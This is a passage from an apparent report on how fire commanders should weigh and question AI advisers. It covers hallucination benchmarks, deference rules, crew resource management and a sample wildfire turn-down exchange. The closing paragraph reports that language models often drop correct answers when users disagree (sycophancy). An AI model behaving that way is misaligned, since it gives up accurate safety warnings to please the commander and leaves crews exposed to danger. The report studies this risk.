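Agreement between the commander and the AI means less if both have relied on the same faulty sensor, since their errors are then related. Using agreement as a guide also requires the commander to have formed an opinion before seeing the AI's.

### How often current models guess

An AI adviser is easier to use if it declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge than if it always gives an answer. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of this with 3,000 factual questions. One of the reported results is a "hallucination rate", which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer.

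The latest figures, from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) in October and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) in November, vary enormously between leading models:

| Model | Developer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
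| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

The guessing rate is a share of only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11% of the other 42%, or about 5% of all questions, so its full answers were right about 93% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5's published scores imply that it answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly, so its full answers were right about 79% of the time. If p at the furniture shop were 93% for Carbon and 79% for Opus, the commander should act on Carbon's advice and check Opus's.

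They are not values of p, though. The questions cover fields such as law, health and software, and Artificial Analysis has removed the ones that most models could answer. An adviser that looks up answers in a department's own building records might do far better, while one that has to interpret an unclear radio message might do worse.

A model that guesses less can also give fewer correct answers. Gemini 4 Argon was wrong on only about 2% of questions, but it answered just 48% correctly. For every 100 questions, a commander using Argon instead of Carbon would get two or three fewer wrong answers, but also ten fewer correct ones. Argon is the better choice if a wrong answer could send a crew into a basement fire, but not if it would only send them to the wrong corner to look for a hydrant.

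These figures go out of date quickly. The rate fell from 92% to 51% between one OpenAI model and GPT-6 Astra, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Google released four models in seven weeks this autumn, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Developers' own figures can change too, as when OpenAI repeatedly revised some of its evaluation results for GPT-6 Astra after launch (Forlini, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, 2026). A department should therefore require its vendor to announce any change of model, and should stop relying on its old estimates of p when the model changes.

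The most careful settings may also be too slow for an emergency. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra takes about 214 seconds to begin its answer, compared with a median of 16 seconds for models at similar prices, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. At half a point of harm per minute, that wait would add nearly 1.8 points, more than the officer's walk round the furniture shop. The guessing rates in the table come from high or maximum effort, so a department that chooses a faster setting has to measure p at that setting.

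### A deference table

Commanders won't solve an inequality during a fire, so the department can do the calculations beforehand and reduce them to two questions that a commander can answer quickly. The first is whether the action is easy to undo, which mostly determines H. The second is how long the commander can wait, which depends on d.

| | Seconds to act | Minutes to act |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | **Follow:** a crew steps back from a doorway after a heat warning. | **Follow while checking:** a spare engine sets off for the back of the building while an officer there reports what she sees. |
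| **Hard to undo** | **Human only:** the commander decides whether to send a crew into a burning basement to reach a caller. | **Check first:** before cutting a vent in the roof, the crew confirms where the fire is. |

"Follow while checking" is often the best choice when it is available. In the furniture shop example at p = 0.8, if the commander could bring the crew back after two minutes with only 2 points of harm done, moving the crew while the officer looks would cause an average of about 2 points of harm, compared with 2.8 for checking first and 4 for following without a check. But once the crew has moved, the check may never happen, because busy commanders seldom review a plan they have committed to. The commander should therefore give the check to a named person and ask for an answer by a set time.

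The formula alone would not produce the "human only" box. When delay is very dangerous, acting on the AI's advice is better than checking it, but the commander's own judgement may be better than either. In that box, the AI can still supply information, such as a floor plan or the temperature at the basement door, but it doesn't recommend what to do. Some decisions belong there however much time is available. For example, if a commander can reach only one of two trapped families, there may be no agreed right answer, in which case p has no meaning.

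Some evidence supports withholding advice in this way. In an experiment by Noti and Chen, described by Swaroop and colleagues, people predicted reoffending better overall when they saw the AI's advice only where it was more likely than they were to be right. But people may rely more on advice they see less often. The online workers in Swaroop and colleagues' own study did so, but only when they were not under time pressure.

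The table is a starting point, and good data should override it. If tests show that an AI predicts roof collapse far better than any commander, a department might sensibly adopt the automatic evacuation signal discussed earlier. An action's place in the table can also depend on the situation. Leaving an empty room is easy to undo, but leaving may be irreversible when the crew is a few metres from an unconscious child.

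### Deciding before seeing the advice

A table can list when commanders should check the AI's advice, but how well they check depends partly on how the screen presents that advice. The commander can make a provisional decision before the AI's recommendation appears. This prevents the recommendation from anchoring the commander's judgment and shows whether the two disagree.

In Swaroop's study, hurried workers copied fewer of the AI's poor answers when they decided before seeing the AI's answer, but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and were about equally accurate. At half a point per minute, a commander would lose about 0.12 points to the extra time, compared with one point for a two-minute check.

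Swaroop and colleagues found that deciding before seeing the AI's advice affected workers differently. Among those who often copied the AI's poor answers, it raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%, but on easy puzzles it only slowed them down. Workers who copied less were about equally accurate either way, and usually faster if they saw the advice at once. This was an exploratory analysis of part of one experiment, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

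It still suggests that a department could use exercises to find out which officers over-rely on the AI, and ask those officers to decide first, but they might resent being singled out. It would be simpler to ask everyone to decide first, but only on decisions marked "check first".

Deciding first takes time, and it may also make people less open to advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Fogliato and others suggesting that this can happen when experts have put effort into their own answer. The trauma providers' reluctance to change their minds fits this. A commander who says "I'm leaning towards the north side" may find it easier to change course than one who has already announced the decision over the radio.

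### Delays and forced questions

A screen can also make people pause, for example by disabling the "accept" button for ten seconds or asking a question before the commander can proceed. The argument for a delay comes from experiments such as Rastogi's, described earlier, in which people with more time moved further from an AI's wrong predictions. But a commander can spend those ten seconds just waiting for the button to light up, while a question at least gives them something to think about.

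*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) makes a philosophical case for this kind of friction. It distinguishes a weak form of automation bias, in which people don't look at the evidence against the machine, from a strong form, in which they see the evidence and follow the machine anyway. One example is from the 2003 Iraq War, when the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. The operators had followed the system's automated classification even though they had noticed some of its displays were wrong.

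The right question depends on whether the person already has a reason to doubt the system. An officer who hasn't looked at the roof needs to be asked, "What can you see at the roof?" The Patriot operators already had a reason for doubt, so they needed something more like "Why do you trust this classification when the display is wrong?"

Jovchevski and colleagues favour "reflection machines", software that prompts users to consider why a recommendation was made, what else might explain the facts, and what it may have missed. They also propose "defeaters", explicit signals that the system may be unreliable and that the user should look at other evidence. At a fire, a defeater might read "Two of the four roof sensors are offline". Defeaters are probably more useful to a commander, because they appear only when there is a specific reason for doubt and take a second to read.

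The paper mostly argues for the value of friction and doesn't test either tool. It acknowledges that people with only seconds to decide may have no time for structured reflection, and that users may start answering the questions mechanically. It suggests that varied follow-up questions would prevent mechanical answers. That might work in a hospital meeting, but a captain with a crew inside a burning building is more likely to switch the software off.

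### Reasons and stated confidence

The evidence on whether showing an AI's reasons helps people judge its advice is disappointing. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to decide whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Everyone received an AI's recommendation, and about half also saw which features of the car had influenced it. The AI was right 98% of the time in testing, so the researchers altered some inputs to make it produce clear mistakes.

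The explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found the AI transparent were less likely to abandon a correct answer for its wrong one. But they also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with accepting more wrong advice. Neither attitude had a comparable association with accepting right advice. The researchers randomised only the explanations and measured the attitudes in a survey afterwards, so the links between attitudes and choices may not be causal.

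These participants did not face a deadline either. The hotel-review workers described earlier were timed, and having explanations to read made their choices worse. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite research in which explanations did not reliably stop people from accepting an AI's errors, and sometimes made them accept more of those errors.

The AI should still give commanders reasons for its instructions. A reason is most useful when someone can quickly compare it with the scene. "Move to the back because the rear door is at 300 degrees" gives an officer something to check, whereas a bar chart of the model's ten most influential inputs mainly makes the system look thorough. No experiment in this group compares the two at an emergency, so this recommendation is based on reasoning about how people check advice rather than on a measured benefit.

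The department could use the AI's stated confidence as p if that confidence is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about nine in ten recommendations given 90% confidence prove correct. The screen could then show "check first" whenever the stated confidence fell below the break-even point for that decision. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Parasuraman and Manzey that found automation bias tends to increase when users don't receive confidence feedback on each case.

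But badly calibrated confidence is worse than none. Suppose the AI shows 95% confidence at the furniture shop when recommendations of that kind are right only 80% of the time. The commander would act at once, causing an average of 4 points of harm instead of 2.8. A model with a high guessing rate may also show too much confidence. A department should compare stated confidence with results for each type of decision before it lets commanders see the numbers. It will seldom have enough cases to do this for rare incidents, so the screen should show "not tested on this type of fire" instead of a percentage.

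### Warning that a decision matters

An AI can also warn that a decision is important without recommending anything. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. Everyone played full games. In some, the AI showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it told them at such moments only that the decision was critical. In the rest, they had no help.

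Showing players the best move and giving them only a warning were both better than no help. Players who were shown the best move improved most on that move but did worse on the moves that followed, making more mistakes, taking longer and struggling to regain their rhythm. Players who received only a warning thought harder, improved somewhat less on the critical move, and played better afterwards. For experts, warnings gave more than 70% of the benefit of being told the move, while novices gained less from them.

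This shows that the check-first rule leaves out how following advice can affect later decisions. The recommended moves were excellent, but the players did worse because they hadn't worked out the position for themselves. A commander who moves a crew on the AI's recommendation may also understand the fire less well when the next decision comes, perhaps just as the AI loses its sensors. In the worked example at p = 0.9, following the AI scored only 0.025 points higher than checking, so checking would be the better choice if following made later decisions worse by more than that.

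A chess program has complete information about the position and can identify the critical moments very reliably. A fireground AI has less complete information and identifies critical moments less reliably, and officers will soon ignore it if it calls every decision critical. The result also depends on the user's expertise. An experienced commander might need only "The basement crew has one way out", while a new captain, alone for the first ten minutes, might need to hear "Get a second ladder to the back".

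Poulidis and colleagues accept that explicit instructions are better when speed matters more than reflection, provided the AI is reliable. Their example is a pilot who has to change course immediately to avoid a collision. This case matches the "follow" box of the table.

### When friction is worth the seconds

The strongest objection to checking the AI's recommendations before following them is that delays are dangerous in an emergency. A 15-second question attached to each of 40 recommendations would take ten minutes of a commander's time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, 38 of those 40 questions would delay a correct decision.

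The objection is decisive for alarms, because nobody should have to answer a question before telling a crew to leave from under a falling roof. It is much weaker for irreversible decisions that take commanders minutes to make. Say the 15-second delay loses an eighth of a point and wrong advice loses 20 points. At p = 0.95, the question then makes up for the delay if it catches one error in eight, provided it rarely makes the commander reject good advice.

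Nobody has measured whether a forced question would catch that many errors on a fireground. A department that wants to add friction should therefore start with the simplest form, having the commander say a provisional decision aloud before looking at the screen, and use it only for decisions marked "check first". This takes a few seconds, needs no new software, and lets the rest of the command post hear when the AI's recommendation differs.

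## Getting responders to question the AI and the commander

A commander who states a provisional decision aloud gives others a chance to object, but someone still has to speak up. In an emergency team, the person with the best reason to object is often junior, like the firefighter who feels the warehouse roof sag. Much of what hospitals and fire services teach about speaking up comes from airlines, which have worked on this problem since the late 1970s.

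### Two crashes that changed cockpit training

On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 was waiting to take off in fog at Tenerife while a Pan Am 747 taxied along the same runway. The KLM captain, one of the airline's most senior instructors, started to move. His first officer pointed out that they had no clearance from air traffic control, and the captain told him to ask for it. The controller then read out the route to fly after take-off but did not give permission to take off. The captain set off down the runway, and this time the first officer didn't stop him. The flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear of the runway. The captain answered firmly that it was, and nobody raised it again before the two aircraft collided, killing 583 people.

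Ambiguous phrases and radio messages that blocked each other also contributed, so the captain's standing can't explain the whole accident. But the first officer had already corrected the very senior captain once, and may have found it harder to do so again a minute later.

In December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 approaching Portland, Oregon, had a problem with its landing gear. The captain circled for about an hour while the crew worked on the fault and prepared the cabin for a rough landing. The first officer and flight engineer mentioned the falling fuel level several times, but neither told him plainly that they had to land at once. The engines ran out of fuel and the aircraft crashed in a suburb, killing 10 of the 189 people on board.

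The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the captain for not responding to his crew's remarks about fuel, and criticised the other two for failing to get their concern across. It wanted captains to learn participative management and other crew members to learn assertiveness. Crew resource management (CRM) developed from this idea in the early 1980s. The captain still makes the decision, but CRM teaches crews to brief each other before they start, cross-check each other's actions, say what worries them, and divide the work so that somebody keeps flying while others deal with a fault.

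Speaking up does little if the captain doesn't respond. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, studied transcripts of cockpit recordings from 172 accidents. In all but two, someone in the crew had raised a safety concern. On one flight, the engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the captain was looking for a strobe light on the ground. Nobody acted on either warning, and the aircraft stalled. In 33 of the accidents, crews repeatedly ignored or rejected warnings. Crews generally listened less well to juniors than to captains. Crews that listened poorly also raised fewer concerns, although poor listening accounted for only about 4% of the variation between accidents.

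Warnings were nearly universal, but a single remark was enough for an accident to count, so those crews may have kept many other worries to themselves. Even a prompt response to a warning can come too late. On the United flight, the engines were already failing when the first officer said "We can't make anything". The captain immediately ordered a mayday call, which Noort and colleagues use to illustrate the best kind of response.

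Accident recordings also leave out every flight on which somebody spoke up, the captain listened and the aircraft landed safely, which makes it hard to judge CRM from them. After CRM training was introduced, the crews in these accidents listened better but raised fewer concerns, and the change was concentrated in airlines from countries where people are less accepting of unequal power. The drop in concerns could mean that the training failed, or that flights with clear warnings had stopped crashing.

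### How medicine and the fire service took it up

Anaesthetists brought CRM into medicine around 1990, using patient simulators instead of flight simulators. TeamSTEPPS, a later US government programme, spread similar methods to other hospital teams.

*Axing the totem pole*, an article from MDDUS, a British organisation that defends doctors, describes one reason hospitals wanted assertiveness courses. A medical student told two surgeons that she thought they were operating on the wrong side. They ignored her and removed the patient's healthy kidney, and the patient died a month later. MDDUS uses the case to explain how a steep authority gradient makes subordinates stay silent or give in. But this student did speak up, so an assertiveness course would have been more useful to the surgeons if it had also taught them to stop and check.

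The International Association of Fire Chiefs began promoting crew resource management to fire departments in the early 2000s. The approach clearly influenced the National Wildfire Coordinating Group's *Incident Response Pocket Guide* (2025), a booklet for US wildland firefighters. It gives everyone on the fire five communication duties: to brief others, debrief their own actions, pass on hazards, acknowledge messages, and ask when they don't know something. The booklet also lists hazardous attitudes, several of which American pilots learn under nearly the same names. The list includes "anti-authority", meaning disregard for the team effort, and "group think", meaning fear of speaking up or disagreeing. Firefighters therefore need guidance on how to question orders without treating them as optional.

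### When a senior makes a dangerous mistake

Most experiments on challenging a senior colleague take place in simulated operating theatres and resuscitation rooms. Researchers ask a senior doctor, or an actor playing one, to make a serious mistake, then see whether anyone objects.

In *Do Residents and Nurses Communicate Safety Relevant Concerns?*, 59 physicians and 18 nursing staff helped to anaesthetise a simulated patient. The attending physician, whom they knew, deliberately created seven critical situations and gave two potentially fatal drug orders. Team members challenged the physician in only 28% of the situations that called for it. Of those challenges, 35% were oblique, and in another 25% the speaker raised the problem and then dropped it. The remaining 40% were clear enough to start a discussion, which means that a clear challenge came in about one in nine of the situations that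 called for one.

The researchers asked the silent participants why they had not spoken up. In 35% of cases, they had noticed a conflict between the plan and what they knew but had decided not to mention it. Only 12% cited the physician's authority, and 37% had no answer. Another 8% said attending physicians broke the standard procedures every day. If crews see an AI adviser disregard local procedures and nothing bad happens, they may come to treat its next departure as normal too.

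When participants could solve the problem without speaking, 65% did so. A nurse who silently corrects a setting may protect the patient, but a fire crew that silently ignores an order creates a new danger, because the commander keeps planning as if the crew were where it was ordered to be.

In Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues (2017), *Errors During Resuscitation*, an actor playing a senior physician walked in partway through the simulated resuscitation of an infant and ordered a heart drug at the wrong dose and given the wrong way. Of 48 teams, 24 followed the order. Teams that challenged it more effectively were less likely to follow it, and how often teams obeyed differed between hospitals. Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013), in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, found that most anaesthesia trainees obeyed a supervisor's order to transfuse a patient who had explicitly refused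 blood for religious reasons. Most didn't question the order even in teams that the researchers had set up to be non-hierarchical.

The evidence conflicts on whether a friendlier senior makes people more likely to challenge wrong orders. Delaloye's teams followed the wrong order more often when the actor behaved more hierarchically. Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015), in *Power and conflict*, deliberately varied the senior's behaviour. Some trainees worked with a senior who followed a strict script and others with one who followed an open script, but this made no significant difference to how well they challenged wrong decisions. The study had only 34 trainees, so it could have missed a modest effect. In Delaloye's study, a weak team may have encouraged the actor to be more domineering. Commanders should still be approachable, but a department can't assume that an approachable commander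 will hear every objection.

Beament and Mercer (2016), in *Speak up! Barriers to challenging erroneous decisions of seniors in anaesthesia*, found that junior anaesthetists did challenge a senior's scripted mistake effectively. Those with an extra year of experience did so faster and better. They combined clear words with attention-getting gestures, which a firefighter speaking by radio cannot use.

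People also have sensible reasons for being indirect. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, a study of simulated childbirth, junior staff mostly hinted at the obstetrician's mistakes, mainly because, they said, the patient could hear them. Senior staff were receptive to the hints. Similarly, when a captain contradicts the commander over an open radio channel at a fire, every crew hears it. But hints are much easier to miss over a noisy radio than in a delivery room. It would be better for commanders to treat blunt objections as ordinary radio traffic, so that responders can speak clearly without seeming rude.

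These experiments come from medicine, where people who stay silent are rarely in danger themselves. Firefighters may speak up more readily when their own lives are at risk, as the pilots apparently did, but the childbirth paper cites earlier work in which people stayed silent even then.

### Does the training work?

Randomised trials have had mixed results on whether training makes people more likely to speak up. In *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, 71 practising anaesthetists took a 50-minute workshop either before or after a simulation in which a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each created a problem. Those who had already taken the workshop spoke up no more than the others. *Simulation-based education to train learners to "speak up" in the clinical environment* (Oner, Fisher and Atallah, 2018) also found no difference in speaking-up scores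 among maternity nurses.

Two other studies found that training helped. Pian-Smith, Simon and Minehart report that teaching improved how residents (doctors in specialist training) spoke up to other physicians in simulated obstetric cases. In Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), *Challenging authority during an emergency*, residents who learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than those who had only general teamwork training.

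The training helped residents but not established professionals, so it may work best before habits form, though four studies of different courses are too few to be sure. The comparison with general teamwork training is more useful to a fire department, because it suggests practising the actual sentences instead of discussing why communication is important. The anaesthetists in the unsuccessful trial also said that a set form of words and a second opinion made it easier to speak. Uncertainty about the problem was one of the main obstacles to speaking up.

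There is less evidence on whether speaking-up training saves lives. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 accounts of crew resource management (CRM) training. Participants generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour, but the reviewers couldn't establish an effect on safety. Accidents are so rare that an airline could train all its crews and still have too few to compare.

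Julia Neily and colleagues reported in 2010 that annual surgical deaths fell by 18% at 74 US veterans' hospitals that had trained their operating teams, compared with 7% at 34 hospitals still waiting for the programme. This is encouraging, but the hospitals were not randomly assigned, and the programme also introduced briefings and checklists, which could have produced much of the benefit even if staff were no more willing to speak up. The fire service seems to have no comparable figures. It is reasonable for a department to adopt CRM, though there is better evidence that it changes behaviour than that it prevents deaths.

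### Set words for an objection

In graded assertion, people start gently and become firmer if nothing changes. A common version has four steps: probe, alert, challenge and emergency action. They might work as follows at the house fire described earlier, where the AI's building record shows no basement, the commander orders a crew in through the front door, and the crew leader sees smoke coming from vents at ground level.

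| Step | What the crew leader does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe** | Asks a question that exposes the possible mistake | "Has anyone confirmed that there's no basement?" |
| **Alert** | States the danger and the evidence for it | "Smoke is coming from the low vents. There may be fire under the floor." |
| **Challenge** | Objects to the plan and proposes another | "We shouldn't go in yet. Let me check the back for a basement first." |
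| **Emergency action** | Acts to get people out of danger and reports it | "The floor is soft. We're backing out now." |

Each step makes the message harder to misunderstand. The flight engineer at Tenerife never got beyond a probe, and the captain could answer his question without looking into it. Responders can skip steps, though, and someone who feels a floor give way should start with the last one.

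The two-challenge rule sets how many times to challenge someone before taking over. KevinMD (2013), a medical website, describes the cockpit version. The pilot who isn't flying asks whether the flying pilot is aware of the aircraft's position or attitude. If the flying pilot doesn't respond, the other pilot asks again, then takes the controls if there is still no response.

This rule covers a colleague who doesn't answer, perhaps because they have fainted or are fixed on another task, but not a captain who answers "I know" and carries on. In the TeamSTEPPS version, described in *Intraoperative Tension Pneumothorax in a Trauma Patient*, a team member whose concern gets no response repeats it and makes sure the other person acknowledges hearing it. If that doesn't resolve the problem, the team member uses stronger wording, known as CUS: "I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable", "This is a safety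 issue". If that also fails, they go to the chain of command or another supervisor.

A crew leader can't take over an incident the way a copilot can take the controls of a plane, so the hospital version of the two-challenge rule suits emergency response better. After two unanswered challenges, the crew leader should raise the objection with the next supervisor or the safety officer. The crew leader may also refuse the assignment, but that doesn't settle who can halt the whole operation.

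Closed-loop communication, the third habit, makes sure that a message has arrived. The receiver reads back the important part, and the sender confirms or corrects it. If Operations tells Engine 3 to hold the south corridor and the captain replies "Engine 3 holding the north corridor", Operations can correct the mistake within seconds. An "accept" button on a tablet is a weaker check because someone can press it without reading the message. Responders can also accurately repeat a bad order, so a read-back should never count as agreement.

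### The wildland turn-down

Wildland firefighters in the United States can formally refuse an assignment. This is called a turn-down, and it occurs when someone has decided they can't carry out the assignment as given and hasn't been able to negotiate an alternative. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group treats reporting safety problems as both a right and an obligation, and expects supervisors to seriously consider the problems reported. A person who thinks an assignment is unsafe must also, as far as possible, identify safer ways to do it.

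The refusal has to rest on an assessment of the risks and of the crew's ability to control them. The 2025 pocket guide gives four grounds:

- The assignment violates safe work practices.
- Environmental conditions make the work unsafe.
- The people assigned lack the necessary qualifications or experience.
- The equipment is defective.

The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The individual tells their supervisor directly that they are turning down the assignment as given. They document the reasons using the standard risk management criteria, such as the ten Standard Firefighting Orders.
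2. The supervisor notifies the safety officer immediately. If the incident has no safety officer, the supervisor notifies the relevant section chief or the incident commander.
3. If the supervisor asks another crew to do the job, the supervisor must tell that crew that somebody has turned it down, and why.
4. If a hazard remains unresolved or someone has committed an unsafe act, the individual also files a report. The form is called SAFENET for hazards on the ground and SAFECOM for aviation.

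The third step prevents a supervisor from offering a dangerous job to one crew after another until somebody who hasn't noticed the danger accepts it. The second crew can still accept, since they may have better equipment or more experience, or the wind may have dropped. But they make that decision knowing why the first crew refused.

The National Wildfire Coordinating Group's *Properly Refusing Risk* applies the same procedure to aircraft. If an airtanker pilot turns down a flight, the base manager notifies the head of air operations or the local aviation leadership, and the base manager or dispatcher tells any new crew that the flight was refused and why. One discussion question for trainees is whether other bases should be told too.

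A turn-down doesn't stop the operation. This makes it easier to use, because a crew leader can protect the crew without claiming to understand the whole fire better than the commander does. It also means a turn-down alone won't protect anyone already doing the dangerous work.

None of the four grounds for refusal mentions AI, and "the computer is wrong" would be a poor reason to refuse. The crew leader should name the condition at the scene that makes the work unsafe. A failed sensor might count as defective equipment, but the stronger reason is usually what the crew doesn't know because of the failure, such as where the fire is.

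### What changes when an AI is behind the order

A human adviser who is unsure often shows it by pausing, frowning or saying "I think", and a crew leader can use these signs to decide whether to ask another question. An AI's recommendation can look equally fluent whether it rests on eight working sensors or one bad one, and a commander who reads it over the radio may leave out any warning shown on the screen. The best question therefore asks for a fact that someone can check, such as "When did the last reading come in?" rather than "Is it sure?"

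A captain who objects to an order the AI supports also has to contradict the AI, and may be told "the adviser agrees with me." If the commander simply passed on the AI's plan, that agreement doesn't add a second opinion. Commanders should tell crews when an order comes from the AI and say what they have checked themselves: "The adviser recommends the rear door. I haven't confirmed the floor." This takes a few seconds and shows the crew where to look for a mistake. It could also make crews hesitate over good advice, so it suits slower, irreversible decisions better than an evacuation signal.

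Contradicting a machine should be socially easier in one respect, because it can't take offence or write a bad appraisal. A crew leader can use this to soften a challenge to the commander. Saying "The adviser hasn't got the smoke at the low vents" corrects the AI's data, so the commander can change the plan without admitting a personal mistake. Unlike a hint, it still states the danger directly.

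No published experiment seems to test whether juniors will challenge an AI's advice in front of a senior who supports it. The experiment in *Human-AI teaming* (Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues, 2023) does examine speaking up in teams that include an AI. The researchers observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses in 45 teams treating a simulated patient in a life-threatening condition. Each team had an AI-controlled ventilator that automatically adjusted the patient's breathing and displayed data about it. The researchers recorded each time somebody consulted the ventilator or asked a colleague for information, and what happened next.

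In the better-performing teams, people were more likely than chance to voice a doubt or contradict a colleague right after consulting the AI. The weaker teams showed no such pattern. In both groups, people spoke up less than expected after asking a colleague for information. In one instance of speaking up, a participant rejected a colleague's diagnosis because the patient's breathing volumes on the ventilator were far too low for it.

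Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people may feel safer raising a doubt when the information comes from an AI. That is plausible, but the study didn't randomly assign teams to work with or without one, and the better teams didn't speak up significantly more often overall. Good clinicians may simply look at the right data before they disagree. The ventilator also provided data rather than recommending a diagnosis, so participants were using it to challenge each other, not disagreeing with its advice.

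Still, the result suggests a use for a fireground AI that supplies information. A new firefighter may find "the air monitor shows six minutes" easier to say than "I think we should leave". But people might also hide behind the technology and keep their own doubts to themselves, as Bienefeld and colleagues acknowledge. A firefighter who feels a roof sag has no reading to quote, but that observation may be the most important one at the incident.

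### Arguing with software that writes faster

Responders who try to argue an AI out of its recommendation may be at a disadvantage even when they are right. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people try to change strangers' minds in text conversations. Most of the 6,923 participants discussed British policy questions. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI shifted attitudes by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, while elite competitive debaters shifted them by about 8.

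The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the debaters. Persuasion rose with the number of claims, whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also very bad at telling which partners had made false claims.

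Coaching had a much smaller effect than the limit on length. The debaters spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. They became about one point more persuasive, which could easily have been chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test emergencies. Their participants chatted for about 14 minutes with a partner whose job was to persuade them, and they couldn't check its claims against a fire in front of them. An AI adviser isn't supposed to push its plan, and a crew leader who can see smoke may be very hard to persuade that it isn't there. The risk is probably greater at the command post, where a commander could read fifteen fluent reasons for a plan before a crew leader gets ten seconds of radio time to object.

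If the result carries over, a department would gain more from restricting the AI than from training its officers in debate. The AI could give one or two reasons that somebody can check, and show the rest only on request. Commanders also need a rule that a crew leader can reopen a decision by raising one relevant fact the AI didn't have, without rebutting its whole argument. The commander can reply that the AI still recommends the plan only if somebody has given it the new fact, and must still explain why the fact doesn't change the plan.

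### A crew leader refuses an assignment

The exchange below is invented. An AI adviser at a wildfire has recommended a fireline (a strip cleared of anything that can burn) running downhill from a ridge to a road. The incident commander has approved the plan, and the division supervisor, who is in charge of that part of the fire, gives the job to Crew 7.

| Step | Speaker | Radio message |
|---|---|---|
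| **Assignment, with its source** | Supervisor | "Crew 7, build line from the ridge down to the creek road. The adviser picked the route and command has approved it." |
| **Read-back** | Crew 7 leader | "Crew 7 copies, ridge down to the creek road. Stand by before we start." |
| **Probe** | Crew 7 leader | "Who has scouted the route?" |
| **Answer** | Supervisor | "Nobody on foot. The adviser used drone images from eleven o'clock." |
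| **Alert** | Crew 7 leader | "There's fresh smoke below us now. The route runs beside a chute, and we have no lookout who can see the fire." |
| **Inadequate answer** | Supervisor | "The adviser gives 90% that the fire stays below the road until four." |
| **Challenge, with an alternative** | Crew 7 leader | "Those images are older than this smoke. The ridge route isn't safe. We can start at the road and work up along the burned edge." |
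| **Decision** | Supervisor | "Negative. That takes two hours longer. Command wants the ridge route." |
| **Turn-down** | Crew 7 leader | "Crew 7 is turning down the ridge route as given. It's unscouted, it's beside a chute, and we have no lookout. We're staying in the burned area and can take another job." |
| **Read-back of the refusal** | Supervisor | "Copy, Crew 7 turns down the ridge route. Unscouted, chute, no lookout. Stay in the burned area." |
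| **Notification** | Supervisor | "Safety officer, Crew 7 has turned down the ridge route. It's unscouted, beside a chute, and has no lookout." |
| **Warning to the next crew** | Supervisor | "Crew 12, I have a job that Crew 7 turned down. It was unscouted, beside a chute, and had no lookout. I've posted a lookout, but the chute is still there. Scout it before you answer." |

The crew leader's three reasons all come from the pocket guide's checklist for building fireline downhill. It requires that the crew's supervisor scout the route first, that the line avoid chutes (steep, narrow gullies that can funnel fire uphill), and that the crew have direct contact with a lookout who can see the fire. The refusal therefore rests on the first ground, a violation of safe work practices, and doesn't depend on how accurate the AI is. Crew 12 may well refuse too, because the line would still be too close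 to the chute even with a lookout posted.

An AI could do the most damage to this conversation when the supervisor cites the 90% figure. The figure comes from images taken before the smoke appeared, but its precision makes it sound like better evidence than a person's impression of some smoke. The crew leader had an answer ready because the supervisor had given the age of the images earlier, when the leader asked who had scouted the route.

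If the smoke had turned into flames crossing below the crew, the leader would have skipped the negotiation and reported that Crew 7 was leaving for its safety zone. The written record of the turn-down should include the AI's recommendation and the time of the data behind it, so that investigators can see what the AI missed.

The warning to Crew 12 is also the step that software could most easily remove. A system that assigns work might record Crew 7 as unavailable and, within seconds, offer the route to the nearest free crew without mentioning the refusal. The department should set the software to hold a refused assignment until the supervisor releases it, and to attach the first crew's reasons to every later offer.

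## Getting the AI to question the commander

Crew 7's leader kept objecting after the supervisor said no. An AI adviser that had detected the same smoke might have stopped objecting, because language models often abandon a correct answer when the user disagrees. This tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy.

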